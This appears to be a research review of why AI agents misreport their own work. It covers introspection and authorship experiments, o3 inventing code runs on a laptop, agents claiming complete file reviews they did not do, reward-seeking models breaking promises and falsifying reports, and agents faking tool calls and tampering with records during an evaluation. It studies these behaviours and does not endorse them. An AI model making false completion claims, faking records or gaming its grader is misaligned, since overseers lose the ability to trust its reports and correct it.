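*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) identified attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that behave differently in hallucinated and well-supported answers. Many are among the models' strongest copying heads. During hallucinations, they often attend to the first token of the context, as copying heads tend to do when they find nothing to copy. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model can fail to find a source and still produce an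 answer.

### A signal separate from the value

The closest thing to an "I have the answer" signal comes from research on agents' memory. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied agents that save facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. They computed attribution graphs for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In those with at least 4 billion, they found a cluster of late-layer features that contributed both to saving facts and to answering from them.

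To find out what this cluster represents, Mao and colleagues copied its activity from one question to an unrelated one in the 8-billion-parameter model. The most likely first token of the answer changed in 110 of 200 cases, but never to the answer from the other question. Copying other features from the same layers changed nothing. They conclude that the cluster carries information about how the model is using its context, not the answer itself. The misfire account depends on this distinction, because a signal that an answer is present can be wrong only if it is separate from the answer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, however, the same procedure changed only 10 of 200 predictions, perhaps because the same function is spread across more features.

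The team also compared prompts with and without a stored memory to find a direction for relying on memory. They tested it on questions where the memory contradicted what the model had learned in training. Weakening the direction moved the 8-billion-parameter model away from the answer in memory. In the largest model, weakening it had the same effect and strengthening it moved the model toward that answer, as expected if the direction controls reliance on the context.

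This is not yet evidence of a misfire. The researchers traced only cases where the model succeeded, and they held attention fixed, so their graphs do not show why a model reads one field and not another. They also measured which of two answers the model preferred, not whether it would report that a memory was missing. The direction was specific to the format. Steering along it had the opposite effect when the team supplied the same facts as ordinary context without calling them memories. A tool result is another format, so reading one may depend on a signal that nobody has yet looked for.

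## How a model knows what it did itself

An agent's report makes claims about what the agent did, such as "I ran the tests" or "I checked the totals twice", as well as about what its tools returned. A model could base claims about its own actions on the transcript, on internal traces of its earlier computation, or on expectations about what an assistant would have done.

The transcript normally includes each tool call and its result, so the model can read that it issued a test command just as it can read the user's request.

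A model also has less obvious, internal traces of what it did. At every position, it computes keys and values, the vectors that attention heads at later positions read. These vectors can reflect what the model was about to write, so a later position has access to more than the words themselves.

A model learns from its training which sentences are likely. If the assistants in its training examples usually ran the tests before reporting on them, the model is likely to write "I ran the tests" whether or not it ran a test command.

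A model can check most claims about its own actions by reading the transcript accurately, without a separate memory of having acted. If it claims to have run a test, for example, it can check whether the transcript contains the command. The main exception is a long task in which the harness deletes or summarises older text, which removes both the original words and the model's internal traces of them.

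A model can't use the transcript to check whether it took a step that left no text. Some claims about such steps must be false because the steps are impossible, such as the claims by OpenAI's o3 model that it ran code on its own laptop. But a model might conceivably have compared two totals internally without writing anything down. To report that truthfully, other than by luck, it would need some access to its earlier computation.

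The model predicts probabilities for the next token, and software outside the network picks one. The model then processes that token exactly as it would if somebody else had put it there, so its internal traces are not a log of its actions. The only evidence of who wrote the token is how well it fits the model's own prediction. A model that distinguishes its own words from inserted ones must therefore somehow estimate what it would have written.

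### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models use internal traces to judge what they did themselves. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply (a prefill). Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

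A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response. It could also compare the word with a stored trace of what it had been about to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" into the model's activity at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted word. The vector was the model's activity when it was about to reply to "Tell me about bread", minus its average activity for other words.

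With the vector in place and the text of the conversation unchanged, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it had meant to use that word and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept made the model call the word an accident less often than injecting an unrelated concept did. Injecting the matching concept later, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

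The effect appeared only in a limited range of layers, peaking slightly past the middle of the model. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed it most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it less strongly. The measure was also generous, because a reply counted as accepting the word even if the model called it intentional and then backed away, as it did in one "bread" conversation. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in only about 20% of trials at the best settings. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable.

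The experiment shows that earlier internal activity can change what a model later claims to have intended. It is weaker evidence that the model stores intentions and looks them up. The vector might instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word later looks like a natural response to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, which shows that the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but it could still have added an association with bread. Lindsey suggested that certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with the earlier prediction, but did not trace such a circuit.

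### Comparing an answer with a plan

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each pairing an open-ended request, such as naming a food to think about, with a specific one, such as describing haggis. They told the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

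In five of the eight topics, inserting a short opening such as "Haggis is" after the open request made the model report a prefill with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the keys and values at the tokens of the user's request with those from the specific prompt. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

When the model had chosen its own topic, the same replacement could have the opposite effect and make it report a prefill that had never happened. This happened with all eight topics, though for some it depended on when the researchers made the replacement.

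The replacement could change the verdict even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs a verdict, using information stored at the positions of the user's request. G. and Lindsey interpret that information as the model's intended topic. But the replacement changes the stored representation of the request as well as any plan. Once the model's later positions use a representation of "Describe haggis", an answer about haggis fits the request. The verdicts without any replacement are better evidence of a plan, because the model reported that the opening was not its own even though haggis also suits a request for any food.

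G. and Lindsey also found a sign of authorship that appears without anyone asking about it. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions:

H = −Σ p·log p

Entropy is calculated from the probabilities a model gives each possible next token, and it is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Five chat models read each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on the other models' answers was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap.

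Part of the explanation is surprise, S = −log p(w), where w is the token that actually appears. The researchers added tokens of varying surprise to a fixed context and found roughly this relationship:

ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

Entropy tended to rise after tokens that were more surprising than the model expected. In the chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. A model processing its own output therefore tends to become more certain of what comes next.

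This signal is perhaps the nearest natural counterpart to a familiar name, because it distinguishes text the model would produce from text it would not. But it does not seem to determine the model's verdict on authorship. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of the replacement's effect that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy, and it changed completely when they applied the rest.

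### Recognising its own work in a transcript

Neither experiment involved tools. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied what models, including agents, say about who wrote earlier turns. It measured only behaviour, so it does not show what happens inside the models.

A controlled test used harmless preferences, such as whether a model favours indie or blockbuster games. When researchers inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they inserted it. It never identified its own text as foreign. These detection rates are probably conservative, because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With more explanation and prompting, detection rose as high as 95% for one type of insertion.

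The researchers then showed models records of coding agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own runs from those of other models fairly well, but was near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the apparent recognition came from a software fault that had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed its answers.

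Google's Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost every run, including most of its own successful ones. These models seem to fill gaps in the evidence with expectations, and some seem to expect their own work to succeed.

Wang and colleagues replaced earlier assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked models to continue. The models almost never objected, although several could identify the replaced turns when asked. An agent that can recognise an unfamiliar step in its transcript may therefore still report the step as its own.

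### Claiming a step that was only planned

In all of these tests, the words were present and the question was who had written them. An agent that invents a call, however, claims an action that is missing from the transcript. Lindsey's result would explain this only if a trace of an intention could make a model claim an action with no sign that it had happened.

Suppose a coding agent is about to run the tests when an error in another file diverts it. When it later writes its final report, its attention heads can still attend to the activations from when it planned the tests, and the model might treat them as evidence that the tests ran. The plan would then play the same role as a familiar name does in Haiku. It would be a usually reliable cue that misleads the model when the planned step never happens.

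This is a conjecture. If the agent had also written "Next I'll run the tests", the agent misreading that sentence would explain the false report equally well. A useful experiment would inject the intention without putting it into words, as Lindsey did with "bread", and measure whether false claims about running the tests became more common.

The same weakness could make an agent claim another agent's work. When several agents share a transcript, one of them may find a step that fits what it would have done. If it judges authorship by how well a step fits, it will tend to claim that step.

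### Training models to report internal states

Two papers from October 2026 examine whether models can report on their own computation when researchers can check the answer. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) borrows the word "proprioception", which refers to the human sense of the body's position and movement. Geiping counts a model's report as proprioception only if it concerns a real internal state that an observer can verify, the state is not directly visible in the text, and natural changes in the state change the report.

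The main example uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Geiping asked these models questions such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". Ordinary training never shows a model the answer, so Geiping trained models for this task. Geiping took the correct answers from the model's current computation at every training step, because answers from an earlier version of the weights would have rewarded the model for guessing from the text.

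The main model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small open model with 32 experts per layer. The table gives its accuracy after training on related groups of questions. The lookup column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for the same token and type of question.

| Question about an earlier token | Chance | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked first? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
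| What was the top prediction that did not come next? | below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| What was the entropy of the prediction? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| What probability did the next token have? | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The question about the next token's probability is the most relevant to authorship, because a model needs something like this to judge whether it would have written a word. Training improved on the lookup by only about ten points. The model was much better at naming a word it had nearly predicted, which could help it notice that an inserted word had replaced the one it would have chosen.

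It is less clear that the model reads a record of what happened. When two experts are almost tied, tiny numerical differences between two ways of running the model can change which expert is chosen. In those cases, the trained model usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which had been chosen. It may have been inferring from the text what its routing should have been. An agent that reports what it would normally have done makes the same kind of inference, and its report is false whenever it did something else.

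Geiping also trained Qwen, GLM and OLMoE models. Their accuracy on tokens from the assistant's own turns varied greatly between families. The experiments did not cover tool calls, and the training left the models' honesty broadly unchanged.

### When a report and a decision share a cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looks for evidence that a model's description of a decision comes from the same computation as the decision. The paper distinguishes faithfulness, which means that a report matches the model's behaviour, from grounding, which means that the report and the behaviour have the same cause. A report can be faithful without being grounded if the model guesses correctly.

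They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on Qwen3-32B. The model learned to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five attributes. One example is Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine by noise, price and other features. The value of an option x was

U(x) = Σ pᵢ·(xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is a random weight for attribute i. The model saw only which option was correct, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

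After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports became accurate although the researchers never trained it to report accurately. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose equally well, but their reports did not become accurate under the same training.

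The researchers then built 32 matched pairs of adapters, each with one model that reported accurately and one that did not. They estimated how much each part of an adapter influenced decisions and self-reports, and compared the two patterns using cosine similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others (95% interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36). Both patterns were strongest at layer 38 in the accurate models, but in the others the pattern for decisions was strongest at layer 49, well after the one for reports.

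Atkinson and colleagues supported this result with an intervention. They kept only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

All the accurate reporters in this comparison came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier checkpoint, so some of the difference in similarity could reflect the length of training. A separate experiment on Qwen3-14B also suggests that where the model stores its preferences matters. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports more accurate than training later layers as well.

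The individual scores overlap too much to identify any one model as truthful. The reports also concern lasting preferences, whereas an agent has to report particular events. The criterion could still apply to agents. An agent's report that a command ran is grounded if the internal components that register whether it ran also determine whether the agent says it did. Removing those components would test this, since a claim that stayed the same must come from somewhere else.

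### What the input alone can explain

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel criticize earlier introspection research and argue that a convincing test has to meet two conditions. The model must need information that the input doesn't provide, and its report must come from a representation of its own internal state, not simply from that state's ordinary influence on the output.

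In some tests of introspection, models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activity. In one, the label described how strongly a model favoured a remembered fact over a conflicting statement in its context. Llama 3 70B predicted two sets of these labels with accuracies of 46% and 54%. Simple probes that saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached up to 50% and 57%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, while the best probes scored 57% and 50%. Input embeddings are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, so the probes had no access to anything the model had computed. Success on these tests therefore doesn't require introspection.

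Singh and colleagues also revisited the experiment in which models had to notice an injected concept. They added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial. The models may have detected that something was odd but not where it came from.

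The critique did not retest the experiment with inserted words, and that experiment better meets the first condition. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the text alone can't explain why the model's answer changed. It is still unclear whether the experiment meets the second condition. The model may call "bread" an accident because the word seems out of place, and the injection may only make it seem less so, which wouldn't require the model to represent its own intention.

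The October papers address the first condition in different ways. Atkinson and colleagues used random preferences, so a model could not have inferred them from the names of the characters or products. Geiping's lookup uses only the token in question, so it is a weaker control than a probe on the whole input.

### Whether models have an "I did this" signal

Researchers have identified features that signal "I know this name", but nobody has yet found a comparable signal for "I did this". Changing a model's earlier internal activity can change whether it identifies words as its own, most clearly in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and in Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers have not identified the features responsible for this, or found an agent that claimed an action because such a signal misfired.

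The reports that LFM2.5 and Qwen3-32B were trained to give show that models can learn to describe some of their internal states and preferences. They don't show that an ordinary agent uses this information when it writes a report.

Most invented tool calls may not need an explanation based on the model's sense of authorship, because the transcript already contradicts them. A better sense of authorship could help with steps the transcript doesn't record. But when a model claims to have run a test and the transcript contains no test command, we need to explain why the missing command didn't stop the claim.

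## Whether agents report success by default

An agent may be inclined to report success at the end of any task unless it sees evidence of failure. Unlike a misfire, this default could produce a false report without any cue that wrongly signals success. A missing test command would then do little to prevent the claim "All 14 tests passed", because the transcript would contain no error message or other explicit sign that the tests never ran.

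This hypothetical success default can take the same form as the earlier sums:

score for "done" = w₁·a(report due) − w₂·a(evidence of failure)

The first term stands for whatever marks the end of a task, and the second for anything that shows the task went wrong. Nobody has found features with these roles.

The proposal reverses the conjecture about tool results, in which a model reports missing data unless a success status or a filled field stops it. The two differ most when the context contains no strong cue either way, because a missing-data default then predicts an honest report and a success default predicts a false one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest about most empty results, which counts against a strong success default when the user asks for a specific value. A report that a task is finished may work differently, because the model can write "done" without supplying a value.

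### How the two defaults compare

| | Declining to answer | Reporting success |
|---|---|---|
| What switches it on | The conversation format and an unfamiliar name | Possibly the end of a task or a request for a report |
| What suppresses it | Recognition of a name or topic | Possibly an error message or other evidence of failure |
| Error when suppression fails | The model declines a question it could have answered | The agent reports success after a failure |
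| Error when suppression happens wrongly | The model invents a fact | The agent reports failure after a success |
| What researchers have shown causally | Steering the features involved changed whether Haiku answered | Nothing yet for features that affect completion reports |

Haiku named the wrong paper because recognizing Karpathy's name suppressed its default of declining to answer. If agents report success by default, their false claims would arise in the opposite way, because nothing suppressed the default when it should have been off.

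The remedies would also differ. Weakening the recognition signal made Haiku decline to name a paper. If agents report success by default, a researcher would instead have to strengthen the evidence of failure or weaken the default.

Nguyen and colleagues found an early push towards answering in ten open models, and a later correction that was often weak. This is the nearest measured parallel to agents reporting success by default, but those models were answering questions rather than reporting on their own work.

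### The laptop that o3 did not have

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, April 2025) is an early record of such claims. Transluce, a research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. Human testers and language models acting as automated investigators generated more than a thousand conversations with it. The team then used software to search the transcripts for actions that the model claimed but could not have taken.

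In 71 of more than a thousand transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. When users challenged claims of this kind, the model often defended them with further invented details. The investigators were trying to elicit false claims, so this rate doesn't show how often o3 made such claims in ordinary use.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards correct final answers may encourage a model to guess. A model trained with code tools may also act as if it still has them when it doesn't. Another proposed cause is specific to reasoning models like o3, which write private reasoning before each reply. The software discards that reasoning between turns, so a model asked how it reached an earlier answer can no longer see its reasoning and may make up a plausible account.

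Discarded reasoning could explain many of the details the model invented after it was challenged. It does not explain a false claim in the first reply, when the model's reasoning is still in the context. A default of reporting success could explain that first claim, but it doesn't easily explain why the model defended the claim after the user objected. The objection was evidence of failure and should have made the model less likely to repeat the claim. Perhaps the objection was too weak, or perhaps the model stayed consistent with what it had already written.

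### False reports from current agents

More recent models still make false completion claims. Tosato gave agents five review tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to read, and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. The files always fitted in the model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file, so an agent that skimmed every file would have passed.

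The table shows what agents reported when they had left at least one file unread.

| Model | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve models | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Opus 5 either admitted the gap or claimed a complete review, while Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the gap. If reporting success by default means a tendency to write that the work is complete, Grok-4.6 showed little sign of it on these tasks.

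Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If evidence of failure suppressed the default of reporting success by degrees, agents that had skipped more should have admitted it more often. But an unread file produces no error message, so these agents may have had little evidence of failure, however much they had skipped.

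Tosato also ran 1,200 reviews in which six models had to either pass part of the work to subagents (agents that the main agent directs) or do it all themselves. More of the reviews with subagents covered every file. Among the reviews that still had gaps, the share that were misleading was higher with subagents (93.8%, up from 80.7%), although the share that explicitly claimed completeness was lower (50.3%, down from 60.5%). An agent that delegates sees less of what its subagents skipped, which might explain the rise in misleading reviews. The comparison is imperfect because the incomplete reviews with subagents may have differed from those without them.

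Developers now look for this behaviour too. Tosato notes that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 system cards, the safety reports released with new models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges in its Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

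In Tosato's tests, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all runs, but another published rate is much lower. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the company Digital Applied to Anthropic's card for those models, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The two results need not conflict, because they come from different tasks and use different criteria. A model may have become honest in the code summaries Anthropic tests without becoming honest about how many files it read.

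Other findings suggest that honesty varies with the situation. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In a separate card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. Neither finding is about agents' reports of completed tasks, so neither shows how often agents falsely report success.

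### Rewards for appearing to finish

Language models go through reinforcement learning after their initial training. They attempt tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing false claim that the work is finished, training will reinforce both.

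Tosato suggests that a report admitting a gap may score lower than one claiming completeness, in which case training would penalise honesty. Tosato did not test this, but Advani provides some indirect support. Advani asked language models to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Three of the judges scored transcripts with confident claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure. The difference did not depend on whether the task had succeeded. A grader with the same bias would reward claims of completion even when they were false. However, Advani's judges were not training graders, and a developer can give a grader access to the full record of an agent's actions.

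Tosato reports that OpenAI, in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Tosato tested came out after that change but still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of incomplete runs. Training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

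Giving one score to a whole attempt, as reinforcement learning often does, could add to the problem. An attempt can include dozens of tool calls and a final report, and a false sentence in the report receives the same reward as the useful work before it. This doesn't in itself favour false claims, but it allows them to persist whenever the attempt scores well.

A model could also learn to report success by default without any grading error. If the training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish every one before reporting, a model that learned "finish the work, then report it" would behave just like one that learned "do some work, then report that it is finished". Their behaviour would differ only later, on tasks they don't finish. Tosato calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere.

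Ordinary training text might have a similar effect before reinforcement learning begins. People usually write "fixed the login bug" after fixing it, and they are less likely to write up failed attempts. A model trained on such text may learn to predict that a description of work will end in success, much as Haiku predicted a sport after "plays the sport of". This conjecture is plausible, but testing it would require training models on text with different proportions of reported failures.

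### Hidden reasoning and the prime number

Halstead and Westover make a more specific argument about deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used to train its o-series models. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of reasoning that applies OpenAI's written rules of conduct. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards replies that follow those rules, but the scoring model receives only the reply, not the reasoning behind it.

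Their example is a short program that looks for the factors of 6,340,427. They told o3-mini to carry out every step of the program exactly as written and then to say whether it had skipped any. A comment in the code implied that the number was prime, although it is 1,861 × 3,407. In the conversation they quote, o3-mini made a few checks and wrongly concluded that the number was prime. It wrote in its reasoning that it had skipped steps, but it wrote to the user that it had not.

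Halstead and Westover argue that the second stage of training would reward a model for lying about how it reached an answer. A model that has taken a shortcut could start again with the requested method, admit the shortcut, or claim to have followed the instructions. The scoring model can't see the reasoning, so all else being equal it will score the false claim highest. Lying is less likely to raise the score if the answer is wrong, since admitting uncertainty might then reduce the penalty. They therefore expect a model to lie more when it is confident that the full method would have given the same answer. In support, they report that removing the comment about a prime number made o3-mini more truthful.

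They also compared two larger models, o1-preview and o1. They say OpenAI left the reinforcement-learning stage out of o1-preview but included it for o1. They gave both models five versions of the prompt, about 30 times each. o1 lied more often according to both their text and their table, but the rates differ. The text says that o1-preview lied in 6.7% of trials and o1 in 27%, while the counts in the table add up to 61 of 151 for o1-preview (40%) and 123 of 150 for o1 (82%).

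The same table does not support their explanation of when models benefit from lying. Two of the prompts differed only in whether the code contained the hint, a comment about a prime number. With the hint, o1-preview admitted to skipping steps in 11 of 30 trials and lied in 12. Without it, o1-preview admitted this in 3 trials and lied in 15, and o1's lies rose from 26 to 30. Removing the hint made neither model more truthful, contrary to the result with o3-mini.

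The comparison between models is also weak evidence about deliberative alignment in particular because, as Halstead and Westover acknowledge, o1 may have had other training too. They also consider that the models may have misunderstood which instruction took priority, since OpenAI's rules allow later instructions to override some earlier ones. A request to check about 2,500 possible factors by hand might seem so unreasonable that the model takes it as an invitation to pretend.

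If their argument is right, a model that had learned from this kind of reward would tend to make false claims mainly when the grader was unlikely to detect them. That is more selective than a success default, which would make "done" the likely report whenever nothing contradicted it.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of o3 that were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and had received no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's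 documents swapped these, so that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader wants completion) − rate(grader wants honesty)

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), measures how often a model behaves dishonestly depending on what its documents say the grader wants. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The paper reports that a version from late in training broke this promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader wanted completion, and far less often when they said that the grader wanted honesty. A version from early in training showed only a small difference. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model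 could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

In one transcript, the model reasoned that admitting failure would fail the grader's tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

This is causal evidence, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed what it had learned about the grader. It also suggests that some dishonesty depends on what the model has learned about grading, whereas a simple default of reporting success would apply whatever the grader rewarded. But neither test included an ordinary completion report. The intervention also altered weights throughout the model, so it does not identify the features or layers responsible.

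### Explanations that need no success default

Some apparent defaults come from the software around the model. Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents work with simulated apps for email, payments and music and record whether they succeeded. In two of its four agent designs, agents that finished always recorded "success", whatever the outcome. This held for all four model families, which suggests that the agent design caused it, so Advani excluded those two designs. In the other two, agents could record either outcome, and they recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status.

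Even a high rate like this does not establish a default inside the model. An agent may simply be estimating the more likely outcome. In odds form:

odds of success given the evidence = usual odds of success × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the same evidence appears after successes and after failures. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, the agents succeeded 4,538 times and failed 1,288 times, so the odds of success before considering any evidence were about 3.5 to 1. An agent that always reported the more likely outcome would claim success unless the evidence was at least 3.5 times as common after failures as after successes. It would often report failures as successes even if it weighed the evidence correctly.

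Those usual odds can't be the whole explanation. The telecom tasks had higher odds of success, about 8 to 1, yet only 3% of failures ended in a false claim, compared with 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer can independently check whether an action worked. Advani suggests this check may discourage false claims, but cautions that telecom was the only domain with such a check and that it differed in other ways.

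The telecom result fits the idea that agents report success by default unless evidence of failure suppresses that report. It also fits an agent that has no default and weighs the evidence. A neural network might also implement its estimate of the usual odds of success as a default. Behaviour alone can't show which of these is happening.

Tosato describes another way a false report can arise, which is closer to the circuit account. Researchers gave a model a single mathematical proof containing a planted error and asked whether it was ready for approval. In some replies, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Tosato suggests that the model may have recognised a standard argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.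 If so, the false approval resulted from recognition and not from a general tendency to report success, but this is an interpretation of the replies.

Agents may also deceive deliberately. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tosato cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tested ways of tampering with them. It is hard to explain faking records for an expected inspection as a default that nothing suppressed.

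Advani and Tosato both measured behaviour without examining the models' internal activity. Tosato also reviews studies of agents' misreporting, which compare reports with actions or outcomes, but does not describe any of them as locating a circuit. Anthropic has found that steering against an internal representation of graders changed Fable 5's behaviour, but representing a grader is different from reporting success by default. To locate such a default, researchers would need to find activity that pushes a model towards saying "done" before it has evidence of success, and show that evidence of failure normally counteracts that activity.

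## Reports built backwards from the desired outcome

A default of reporting success would explain why an agent writes that its tests passed, but not why it adds that there were 14 of them. The agent may instead settle on the outcome first and then produce details to fit it. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing something similar in arithmetic.

### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

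Models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before an answer. These steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare the two in three cases.

In one case, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64 to get its answer, so the written step was faithful to the computation.

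Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't work out directly. The model gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was apparently a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that their method missed a computation. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

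In the last case, Haiku again needed cos(23423), but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5. An honest calculation would run forwards:

x = cos(23423), then answer = 5 · x

The graph showed the model working in the other direction. Features for the suggested answer, 4, combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 and for dividing by 5, which gave

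x = 4 / 5 = 0.8

The model wrote 0.8 as the cosine, which gave the user's answer when multiplied by 5. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It is an example of backward-chained reasoning, in which a model starts from a conclusion and constructs steps that lead to it.

With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 happens to be correct to one decimal place. Someone who checked that step roughly would have found no error. The graph reveals the problem by showing that the number came from the user's answer.

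### Inhibiting the steps and changing the hint

To test this reading, the team inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting any group reduced the activity of the groups that depended on it. When the team inhibited the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's reply moved away from 0.8. The features taken from the user's hint therefore helped produce the supposed cosine.

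The team also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although its reasoning sometimes included doubts along the way.

Haiku therefore followed the hint only when it could not do the calculation. If agents behave similarly, an empty tool result would be like the cosine problem, and a full list of test results would be like the square-root problem. But two problems are too few to establish such a rule. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the example as somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about the result before they looked.

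### The calculator claim

Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, but it had no such tool, so it invented the call. Of the cases in the study, this is the closest to an agent making a false statement about its own work.

The graph shows no calculation behind the guessed number, but it does not show why the model mentioned a calculator when it could have called the number a rough estimate. Finding out would require a graph for one of the words in the claim about the calculator.

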